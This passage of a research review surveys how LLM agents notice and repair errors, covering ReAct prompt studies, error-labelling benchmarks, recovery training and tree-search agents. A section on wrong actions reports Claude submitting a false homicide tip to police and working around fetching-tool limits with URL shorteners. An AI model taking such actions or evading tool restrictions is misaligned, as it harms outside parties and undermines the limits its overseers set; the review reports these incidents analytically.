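Puzzle depth seems to explain much of the difference between the games. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes three steps without a mistake 86% of the time, but 55 steps only 6% of the time. Starting a long task over therefore discards a lot of correct work that backtracking would keep. To test the effect of depth, Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown puzzles together, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking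 model's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, but the result for a smaller model size was unclear.

These were tiny models that played one game each, so the numbers don't carry over to agents. The dependence on depth probably carries over, since it follows from how errors compound. Further training with reinforcement learning improved the backtracking model considerably on Countdown, so its initial weakness came partly from the transcripts.

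### Changing the thoughts in the prompt

The other part of the loop that researchers have altered is the thought. If recovery happens there, worse thoughts should produce worse results.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this on ALFWorld, the simulated household from the original ReAct experiments. They changed only the two worked examples in the prompt. In one version they combined all the thoughts into a single thought at the start. In others they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contains no information about the task, or used examples from a different type of household task. They also inserted two invalid actions, each with the game's reply that nothing happens, and sometimes added a thought explaining why the actions had failed.

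The table shows the percentage of games solved. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One thought at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Invalid actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
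| Invalid actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Different type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance depends on how closely the examples resemble the task, not on the position or content of the thoughts. The last row strongly supports the claim about resemblance. The claim about content is less secure, because Claude 3 Opus, which did best of the four models with the original examples, lost almost half of its successes when the thoughts were empty phrases.

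The two rows with invalid actions are the most relevant to recovery. Examples in which an action fails helped all three GPT models, and GPT-4 the most. Adding a thought that diagnosed the failure did not help any of the four models further, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus won many fewer games with it.

The models' own thoughts were often poor guides too. The action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

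These results are now mostly of historical interest because the study covers a single game, models from 2023 and early 2024, and a kind of worked example that most agents no longer use. A later version appeared in a journal as *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025).

### Reflecting on the state instead of planning the next action

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) kept the thought step but changed what the agent is prompted to think about. The paper's ReAct prompt tells the model to "think about the current condition and plan for your future actions", while its ReflAct prompt tells the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". After finding a spray bottle, for example, a ReAct agent writes that it needs to take the bottle next. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it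 closer to its goal of placing the bottle on the toilet.

Kim and colleagues compared four versions of the same agent on 134 ALFWorld games. One wrote no thoughts, and another wrote a plan at the first step and then only acted. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Model | No thoughts | Plan at the first step only | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
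| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

ReflAct scored highest with every model, though its lead over ReAct ranged from 2.3 to 31.4 points. It also led on two other sets of text-based tasks, but by less on the larger one. With GPT-4o, it solved 57.8% of 211 simulated science experiments, compared with 55.9% for ReAct.

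ReflAct changes more than the subject of the thoughts. Its worked example in the ALFWorld prompt has a reflection before every action, while the ReAct example leaves some actions without a thought. In a further test with Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues had the agent state its situation and its goal and then reason about its next action. This scored 39.6%, better than ReAct but far below ReflAct. Longer thoughts alone therefore don't explain the gain, but the wording of the instruction and the examples may also matter, and nobody has isolated their effects.

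Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a thought affects the next action. They used entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one:

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over all possible actions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct's thoughts. If the logarithms are natural, this is like narrowing an even choice from 3.4 actions to 1.35. A good thought therefore makes the right action much more likely, but a mistaken thought can do the same for a wrong action. When Kim and colleagues inserted false thoughts into a run, the model shifted towards inappropriate actions.

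This explains why ReAct, even with GPT-4o, fails some games that the same model wins without thoughts. In one game, the agent had to find a bar of soap. It took a bottle of soap from a cabinet by mistake and corrected this by putting it back. Its next thought then sent it back to the same cabinet, and it got stuck in a loop. When Kim and colleagues used ReflAct, which replaced that thought with a reflection on the state and goal, the agent searched elsewhere and won. Every game that ReflAct lost was also lost by ReAct, by the agent without thoughts, or by both.

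### Whether recovery happens in the thoughts

A thought can be part of a recovery. In another game, a ReflAct agent holding a lettuce tried to cool it with the fridge while standing at the countertop, and the game's response was that nothing happened. The agent wrote that it had to be at the fridge first, went there and succeeded. But the useful information came from the game's response, and a model can also act on such a response without writing a thought. GPT-4o solved three quarters of the games without thoughts, although it may have made few mistakes in those runs.

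In the stronger models, ReAct-style thoughts after each observation also added little. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did as well with a single plan written at the start. If most of the benefit of writing thoughts came from diagnosing mistakes, they should have done clearly worse with only that plan. Smaller models seem to depend more on repeated thoughts. In the science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% with a single plan.

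Thinking before each action matters more for models trained to reason at length. In Spatial-Gym without the undo move, Qwen 3 32B solved 10.6% of the puzzles with its reasoning mode on and 2.2% with it off, and it reached dead ends more often with it off. Because the model could not take back a move, the reasoning probably helped it avoid bad ones.

A model can switch answers before it writes anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it answers. They read off its preferred answer after each pass and found that it switched from one settled answer to another in 32% of cases. The new answer was correct in 52% of those cases. The study tested only one model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 260 multiple-choice questions. The model received no feedback from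 an environment, so these switches are not recoveries from actions, but they show that written thoughts may leave out part of the model's correction process.

None of these experiments counts recoveries directly, so a higher success rate could come from fewer mistakes or from more repairs. ReflAct probably leads to both. Across the four models, it lowered the share of actions that the environment rejected, which suggests fewer mistakes, and the lettuce run is an example of a repair.

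## Errors and recoveries observed in agent runs

Counting recoveries directly requires marking where each mistake happened in a run and deciding whether the agent repaired it. Researchers have done this by hand, with language models as judges, and with programs that scan the logs for error messages. None of these studies ran a search agent on the same tasks, so they measure how often an agent on a single path recovers, but not how many of its remaining mistakes backtracking would have fixed.

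### Loops in the first ReAct runs

In 2022, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 PaLM-540B runs on HotpotQA, 100 using ReAct and 100 using step-by-step reasoning without Wikipedia. Each set contained 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The table gives the labels for the wrong answers.

| Why the answer was marked wrong | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
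| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

(ReAct's percentages can't be exact shares of 50 runs, since 47% of 50 is 23.5, so the number of labelled failures was probably slightly different.)

The last row describes a fault in the marking. Excluding that row, about two thirds of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors and one third followed a useless search.

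Some runs got stuck in a loop, with the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and failing to work out what to do next. Yao and colleagues call this pattern frequent and specific to ReAct, but don't give its share of the 47%. Searches that returned nothing useful also derailed runs, because the model then had trouble reformulating its thoughts.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" suggests that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, may cause the loops. If the most probable continuation of a repetitive text is another repetition, the run keeps repeating, because no random choice can break the pattern. The paper proposes trying beam search, which keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones. This would be a small tree search over the words of a step, before the agent executes anything.

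They did not test the idea. Random variation alone would probably not have fixed many runs, because repeating ReAct runs improved results only a little on HotpotQA in the LATS experiments. However, nobody counted loops in those experiments.

Few of the 2022 runs recovered late. Only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers used all seven steps allowed, and Yao and colleagues found that raising the limit did not help.

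Their labels can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, because they labelled each run as a whole. Runs in which an agent made a mistake and repaired it were among the correct answers, and the labels for those runs recorded only whether the reasoning and facts were sound.

### How ReInBench defines an error and a recovery

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled individual errors and followed each one through the run. Their dataset, ReInBench, holds 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. In 986 of these runs, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 attempted OSWorld's desktop tasks. In the other 273, an agent that used GPT-5 attempted web tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark.

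An error, in their definition, is an incorrect state that may lead to failure, such as a misread requirement, a wrong tool call, an unsupported assumption or a repeated action that stalls progress. For each error, the annotators marked, where possible, the step where it began, the first step where the agent showed that it had noticed, and the step where the error was gone. They also recorded what observable state would prove the repair. Returning to an earlier state and finding another way forward both counted as repairs, whether or not the agent finished the task.

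At step 3 of one web run, for example, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search.

An agent can also recover without showing that it noticed its error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that already knows which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages. If it then picks the right one, the annotators record a recovery but no point at which the agent recognized its error.

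Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, so they may have been more likely to accept a mistaken label or overlook an error that both models had missed.

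The counting rules also affect the results. Several failed attempts to repair one error count as a single error, but an error that returns after a repair counts as a new one. An agent that keeps making and fixing the same mistake is therefore credited with a recovery each time.

### How often agents recovered

Agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on the OSWorld tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). The two groups also differ in model and agent program, so the gap does not show that recovery is harder on websites. The web logs also contain no screenshots, which left the annotators with less evidence. They would count an error as unrepaired if its repair left no trace in the log.

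The table breaks the results down by model. The last two columns divide the totals by the number of runs.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
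| GPT-5, web tasks | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

These labels separate how often an agent errs from how often it repairs its errors. Unrepaired errors per run fell by two thirds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model made about half as many errors and left 34% of them unrepaired, down from 54%, so making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to the drop than repairing a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 but ended with slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run because it made fewer errors overall.

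The models may have erred on different tasks, so Duan and colleagues also compared the tasks on which all three OSWorld models made errors. On those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore still improves on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the tasks are the same, but part of Kimi's higher overall rate came from tasks that at least one other model completed without an error.

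The three models often recovered on different tasks. Among the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%, and exactly one did so on 52.9%. If the task alone determined whether an agent could recover, the models would have recovered on the same tasks much more often. Restarting with a different model might therefore succeed where the first model got stuck. But part of the difference may be luck, since the dataset has at most one run per model and task.

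None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors and repair a larger share of them, but this report has no comparable labels for them.

### How soon agents noticed and repaired errors

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median repair came two steps after the error on OSWorld and three steps after it on the web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it. Of the errors that agents visibly noticed and eventually repaired on OSWorld, 73.3% were repaired within two steps of being noticed.

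A minority of recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps on OSWorld and 48 on the web. The delay usually came after the agent had noticed the error, especially on the web tasks.

These times cover only errors that the agents repaired. Leaving out the unrepaired errors makes the agents look better at recovering than they were.

The same gap affects the evidence on noticing, the first of the four conditions for a repair. Agents visibly noticed 553 of the 725 errors they repaired and fixed the other 172 without a clear sign of having noticed. Duan and colleagues don't report how many of the 678 unrepaired errors the agents noticed. Agents may have missed some of these errors and noticed others without finding a fix. The difference matters for search because backtracking would mainly help agents that had noticed their errors.

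### Which errors persist

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, reports recovery rates by type of error, which ReInBench does not. Its 4,032 labelled runs cover nine models and 224 tasks, with and without documentation for the software. The language model Gemini 3 Flash labelled the errors, so these labels are less reliable than ones that people checked.

Agents recovered most often from execution errors, where a call fails while it runs. With documentation, they recovered from 54.8% of these errors (by coincidence, the same figure as for OSWorld). Failed calls often return an error message that the agent can act on. Documentation raised the recovery rate by 21.3 percentage points for wrong parameters and by 20.8 points for reasoning failures, so agents often needed information about the right step as well as a sign that the last one had failed.

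When an agent left part of the task undone, the recovery rate was 0.0% with or without documentation. This may partly reflect how runs are labeled, since a run that returned to the missing part would probably not count as incomplete. An omission also produces no observation that could alert the agent, so one would expect recovery to fail here.

Agents can also fail without any visible error when they misunderstand a request. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as personal assistants on 134 tasks, using working copies of email, file and other services. The average score was 17.4 points lower on tasks that left part of the user's goal unstated, yet the strongest models' runs on them looked much like their runs on ordinary tasks. The agents took sensible steps towards the wrong goal, and nothing in the environment would have corrected them. Long and colleagues call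 this a silent failure.

### Predicting whether an agent will recover

A program that backtracks only when necessary would have to predict which errors the agent will repair by itself. Duan and colleagues tested such predictions on 238 OSWorld errors. Their predictor, ReCoF, takes as input the task and up to five steps, ending with the error. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's prediction.

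ReCoF correctly predicted whether an agent would recover about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for asking the language model alone and 61% for always guessing that the agent would recover. It found roughly 70% of the errors that persisted, and about 30% of its warnings concerned errors that the agent later repaired.

These results are too weak to steer a search well, and real conditions would be harder. The researchers told ReCoF which step contained the error, but a search program would have to find it. They also did not act on the predictions, so it is unknown whether intervening at the predicted moments would have solved more tasks.

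### Undoing a mistake and trying something else

ReInBench is only a mild test of whether agents can undo the effects of their mistakes, because its tasks involve browsing, documents and spreadsheets, where a corrective action such as emptying a field or reopening a page is often enough. The short repair times suggest that mistakes were easy to undo in most successful cases. The data don't distinguish returns to an earlier state from workarounds, so we can't tell how often restoring a saved state would have been easier.

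The evidence on choosing a different step is more mixed. Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run. Agents repaired the later error 76.0% of the time when it was of the same type and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type. In the same-type pairs, 79.4% of the later repairs took no more steps than the earlier repair.

Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier repair gave the agent feedback it could reuse. If so, this is a reason to keep the whole run in the context.

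However, there is a simpler explanation. Every pair starts with an error that the agent repaired, so later errors of the same type are of a kind this agent can repair on this task. Distinguishing the two explanations would require deleting the earlier repair from the context and rerunning the agent. The 200 same-type pairs also show that agents often repeated a mistake they had already fixed, although a run with many repeats contributes many pairs.

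Long and colleagues measured the choice after an error more directly. Their program searches each observation for words that signal an error and sorts the agent's next call into one of four groups:

- **Retry unchanged.** The agent makes the same call again.
- **Retry with changes.** The agent calls the same tool with different arguments.
- **Switch.** The agent calls a different tool.
- **Give up.** The agent abandons the attempt.

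From these counts they calculate what they call recovery quality:

recovery quality = (retries with changes + switches) / errors

If an agent meets ten errors, repeats the call unchanged after three, changes the arguments after four, switches tools after two and gives up after one, its recovery quality is (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Despite its name, this measures whether the agent tried something different, and the new call can fail too. A different call isn't always better, since repeating the same call is sensible when a service is briefly unavailable. The search for error words also misses any mistake that produces an ordinary response, and it may count a harmless page that contains the word "error".

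Long and colleagues do not report how often agents chose each response, but they do report how the measures relate to the models' average scores:

| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Planning steps | +0.48 |
| Recovery quality | +0.36 |
| Share of changes that the agent soon checked with a read or a test | +0.35 |
| Share of changes to files the agent had not read first | −0.37 |
| Longest run of calls to one tool, as a share of all calls | −0.58 |

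With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation for recovery quality is lower, so these data are only weak evidence that stronger models respond better to errors.

The strongest correlation is between low scores and looping, which resembles the repeated steps in the 2022 runs. But the looping measure compares only tool names, so ten different shell commands in a row count as one long repetition. A run with a single call also gets the highest possible value. The correlation may therefore come partly from agents that stopped too early or had few tools to choose from.

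### Repaired errors and finished tasks

Agents can repair all their labelled errors and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues compared the labels with the outcomes of 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every labelled error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none.

Repairing only some of the errors was thus no better than repairing none. This fits the simple formula for success over many steps, in which one unrepaired failure ruins a run. However, the comparison does not prove that the repairs caused the successes. Runs with several errors may come from harder tasks, and easy tasks would produce both more repairs and more successes.

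About a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded anyway, so some of the labelled errors did no lasting harm. The 54.8% recovery rate therefore can't be used directly as q, the share of failures repaired, because q covers only errors that would otherwise ruin the run.

Second, 40% of the runs in which the agent repaired every labelled error still failed. Some may have run out of steps after a long repair. The others probably contained mistakes that neither the agent nor the annotators noticed. If so, the true recovery rate is lower than 54.8%, because those mistakes were never counted as errors.

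### Wrong actions that raise no error

An agent can make a serious mistake without anything in the run marking it as a mistake. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described the case and had a form for tips.

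The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

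The site accepted the tip, so the model probably received an ordinary response. The submission also completed the example task the model had set itself. ReInBench defines an error only in relation to the run's goal, so an annotator applying that definition might have found none. The harm was to people outside the run, and the agent could not have learned of it from any observation.

Going back would not have helped either, because reloading the page would have restored what the agent saw but left the tip in the police records. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter limited the damage, and the agent did nothing to repair it. *WebOperator*, the search agent that postpones potentially destructive clicks, would probably have delayed this one, but its rules would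 still have allowed it later in the run.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four types of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Fortune reports that in another case a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

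In most of the cases, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction. For example, Claude used URL shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Long and colleagues would count fetching a page through a different address after a refusal as a retry with changed arguments, which raises recovery quality. Their measure can't distinguish obstacles the agent should get around from limits it should respect.

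Stopping before an irreversible step avoids this kind of harm, but it also lowers scores on tasks that require such a step. Long and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes worked out the right action but did not send the email or submit the form. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 68.8 points on their benchmark, compared with 76.0 for the best model, and Long and colleagues attribute part of the gap to this caution.

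## Training experiments on recovery and on choosing where to resume

The recovery rates in the previous section are for agents as their developers released them. Training experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, sometimes from exactly the same point in a run. Some train a single-path agent to repair its mistakes, while others let the agent return to an earlier node and train it to choose which one.

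### The same failed call, before and after training

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on whole runs. Their main method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task 16 times, then makes the steps from better-than-average attempts more likely and the steps from the other attempts less likely. The reward depends only on the outcome and contains no separate term for recovery.

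The recovery test used 191 histories that each ended in a failed tool call, 100 from the untrained model and 91 from the trained one. The calls came from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. Each model then wrote one next action for every history. The trained model corrected 79 of the calls (41.4%) and the untrained model corrected 52 (27.2%). In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't accept.

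Both models read the same text, so differences in their earlier choices can't explain the gap. The call has already visibly failed, so the experiment tests only one of the four conditions for a repair, choosing a different step. Each model gets only one try, and both might have corrected more calls with a second.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models on ordinary steps, using two tasks where they could score a single action. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, a program can calculate exactly how good each move is. In the programming task, the agent submits code, reads the test results and revises the code. From the same randomly chosen states, the trained 4B model chose a better action than the untrained one in only 42.8% of cases on FrozenLake and 46.8% on programming.

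The pattern reversed when the researchers inserted an error just before the choice, and the trained model did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. When both models continued from the same error, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake and 38.5% on programming, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained model.

In the formula for success over many steps, this kind of training seems to raise q, the share of failures repaired, while leaving the error rate e about the same or slightly higher. But the inserted errors were artificial, either a random move away from the goal or code that a smaller model had damaged. An agent may have more trouble recovering from a mistake that follows from its own reasoning.

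Repairs also use up turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the normal turn limit and with the full limit.

| Training | FrozenLake, quarter of turns | FrozenLake, all turns | Programming, quarter of turns | Programming, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO with the full turn limit | 28.7 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 59.0 |
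| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 38.1 | 61.2 |

With few turns, standard training made the model slightly worse. The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, which draws a turn limit for each training task, between a tenth of the usual limit and all of it, and tells the model the limit. A model that often has too few turns to fix its mistakes has to get more steps right the first time, and individual steps did improve with BudgetMix.

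Better recovery also doesn't help with irreversible actions, where the model has to avoid the mistake in the first place.

### Training on resumed runs

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, trained the same small models to recover from their errors. They first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered without this training, on BFCL and on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow company rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every clearly wrong step and judged whether a later step had fixed it. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it repaired all of them in 14.19% of the runs that contained an error. On τ²-bench alone, it repaired all of them in 3.37% of such runs.

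These rates are far below the 54.8% that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, but their agents used much stronger models, and people checked their labels.

Li and Cai's method starts with eight ordinary runs per training task. It then looks for places where a run needed help:

- **Runs that split.** The program merges the eight runs into a tree wherever their steps are identical, and finds the branching points where the outcomes differ most. At each, it takes the run with the lowest reward and compares it with another that did at least as well.
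- **Runs that loop.** The program finds a place where the last two actions and their results repeat an earlier pair.

In both cases, a stronger model reads the relevant steps and writes a short hint, such as what to check or try next. The program restores the environment to a snapshot from the weak run, adds the hint to the latest observation, and lets the agent continue to the end. The snapshot normally comes after the doubtful steps, which stay in the context, so the agent practises corrective actions rather than backtracking.

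The method gives credit to individual actions as well as to whole runs. For an ordinary action at a branching point,

credit = average reward of the runs that took this action − average reward of all the runs that reached this point

Suppose four runs share the same opening and two of them succeed. If both successful runs looked up the customer's order next, that action gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both failed runs issued a refund next, that action gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. In a resumed run, every action after the hint gets a credit equal to the new outcome minus the old one. The method then rescales the credits and limits them to between −1 and 1.

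Before the training update, the program deletes the hint from the text, so the model learns to take the corrective step without a hint, as it will have to in use.

Qwen3-8B's average score across the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 under Reinforce++, a standard method that rewards only outcomes. The new way of assigning credit scored 43.2 without any resumed runs, so it accounts for about half of the difference between the two methods. The resumed runs account for the rest.

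The effect on recovery was small. Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share the agent repaired, and *ReflectPO* raised that share by 2.49 points over Reinforce++. If the share stayed near the original 18.74% under Reinforce++, the ReflectPO agent repairs about 21% of its wrong steps. Most of the higher score therefore probably came from making fewer mistakes.

One repair after training illustrates the method's aim. A user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the amount to dollars and set the limit in the same turn, so it set 20,000 instead of 2,857.14. The tool accepted this without an error. In its next thought, the agent compared the two results, recognised the mistake and set the right limit.

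This kind of error may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about outcome-only training, which improved recovery for Zhu and colleagues but barely did for Li and Cai. In the BFCL test, the agent could see when a call had failed. A judge that marks every wrong step also counts steps that look normal to the agent, and the agent has to notice those mistakes before it can choose differently.

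Two other papers also train models to recover from errors. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), a separate model diagnoses each failed run, and the agent then makes several new attempts with the diagnosis in its context. This raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7 points. In Li and Cai's comparison, the method raised the 8B model's average score from 39.6 to 42.0 but lowered the 4B model's from 33.2 to 32.0. *ReTerm* (2026) has a stronger model take over from command-line states where a 9B model failed, and trains the smaller model on about 10,000 of these rescues.

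*PivotOPD* (2026) tests recovery over the rest of a run most directly. It replayed 72 pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld, the household game, and let Qwen3-8B continue eight times from each. A standard form of teacher-guided training raised the recovery rate for 20 of the mistakes, lowered it for 4 and left 48 unchanged. Training that concentrated on pivotal mistakes improved recovery on most of the mistakes.

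### An agent that chooses where to resume

The agent-directed search in *TreeFlex* works like this:

1. The model acts as a navigator. It reads the task and a short summary of every saved node, picks one node and writes an instruction for what to do there. Its first pick must be the root.
2. The program restores that node. For research questions, this means the summaries along the path from the root. For software tasks, it means the full text of the path and a snapshot of the code.
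3. The same model now acts as a worker. It follows the instruction with the usual tools and reads nothing from other branches.
4. The worker ends its segment by saving a new node with a summary, or by proposing a final answer.
5. The navigator reads the result. It approves the answer, or picks a node and writes another instruction.

*TreeFlex* calls the two roles Reflection and Execution. In the shopping example, the worker might save one node for the result list and another for bottle A, summarized as "holds only 0.75 litres". The navigator could then pick the result list and write "open bottle B". The worker would return to the result list without the visit to A in its context, but would still benefit from that visit through the navigator's instruction.

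This is full backtracking, but the navigator's own text only grows. The navigator is a ReAct loop whose task is a tree search, with choices of node as its actions and the worker's reports as its observations. The worker also follows a single path within each segment, which usually lasts many turns, so it has to repair any mistake there by moving forward.

Training treats a whole search as one run with one reward for the final answer. The program trains the model on each piece of text with the same context the model had when it wrote it. The rules deduct reward for failed tool calls and, on research questions, for searches outside the instruction, but they give no reward for branching or returning. If the model learns to go back, it is because going back led to correct answers.

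In one successful training run, the model had to identify a piece of music from clues about its video, a 2017 article and its composer. The worker proposed the right piece early but had no evidence for the video's date. It then found press releases from December 2015 and misread them as contradicting the question. The navigator tried a new branch from the root, which found no rival candidate, and then returned to the node with the press releases. There the worker rechecked the sources and saw that 2015 was within the allowed range. Returning to the node restored useful evidence, but the restored summary still contained the misreading, which the worker corrected in a new step.

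### Results on research questions

The main test used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents in a fixed collection. Each agent attempted every question eight times. All the agents in the table started from Qwen3-4B and had the same amount of reinforcement learning. Flat ReAct is the plain loop. FoldAgent sends subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each, which shortens its context, but it can't return to an earlier state.

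| Agent | Context limit (tokens) | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of eight runs | Tokens generated per run | Searches and documents opened per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ReAct | 32,000 | 41.5% | 56.0% | 829 | 5.4 |
| Flat ReAct | 254,000 | 42.7% | 54.7% | 1,501 | 8.0 |
| FoldAgent | 32,000 | 42.8% | 55.3% | 1,990 | 12.8 |
| *TreeFlex* | 32,000 | 48.8% | 66.0% | 5,677 | 30.4 |

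The tree search's accuracy was 7.3 points higher than flat ReAct's, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 11.3 points. It also generated about seven times as many tokens.

Before training, *TreeFlex* scored 43.6% and flat ReAct 36.2%, a gap of 7.4 points (5.7 points with an untrained 30B model). Training added about 5 points to each method's score. So the saved nodes and the division into two roles helped, but there is no evidence from this experiment that training taught the model to backtrack better.

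Most of the gain came from the hard questions, defined as those that a separate flat ReAct agent failed in all eight attempts.

| Questions | Number | Flat ReAct | FoldAgent | *TreeFlex* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58 | 90.5% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Medium | 25 | 28.5% | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Hard | 67 | 3.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% |

The hard group accounts for more than half of the 7.3 points when the groups are weighted by number of questions. The medium group is so small that its difference could be due to chance. *TreeFlex* made about 30 searches per run on hard questions, compared with 9 on easy ones. Flat ReAct made fewer than four at every level of difficulty.

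Repeating the flat agent did not close the gap. Its eight runs solved 56.0% of the questions at least once, compared with about 99% expected if the runs were independent. Across all eight runs, it opened only about five different documents per question and read 34% of the documents that contained relevant evidence, the same share as a single *TreeFlex* run.

To compare the agents at a similar number of searches and document reads, the researchers took a majority vote over several flat runs. Five flat runs made 27.0 searches and reads in total, nearly as many as one *TreeFlex* run, and their majority answer was right 44.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for *TreeFlex*. Voting over eight flat runs raised accuracy to 44.8%.

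The result reverses if a perfect judge picks the answer. Eight flat runs generated about 6,600 tokens, slightly more than one *TreeFlex* run, and at least one of them was right on 56.0% of the questions. Repeated ReAct would therefore be the better choice on tasks where a program can easily check answers, which is usually not possible for research questions.

### Software tasks without a plain baseline

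On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, *TreeFlex* used the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent, released instructions | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent, rewritten instructions | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| *TreeFlex* | 51.1% | 54.9% |

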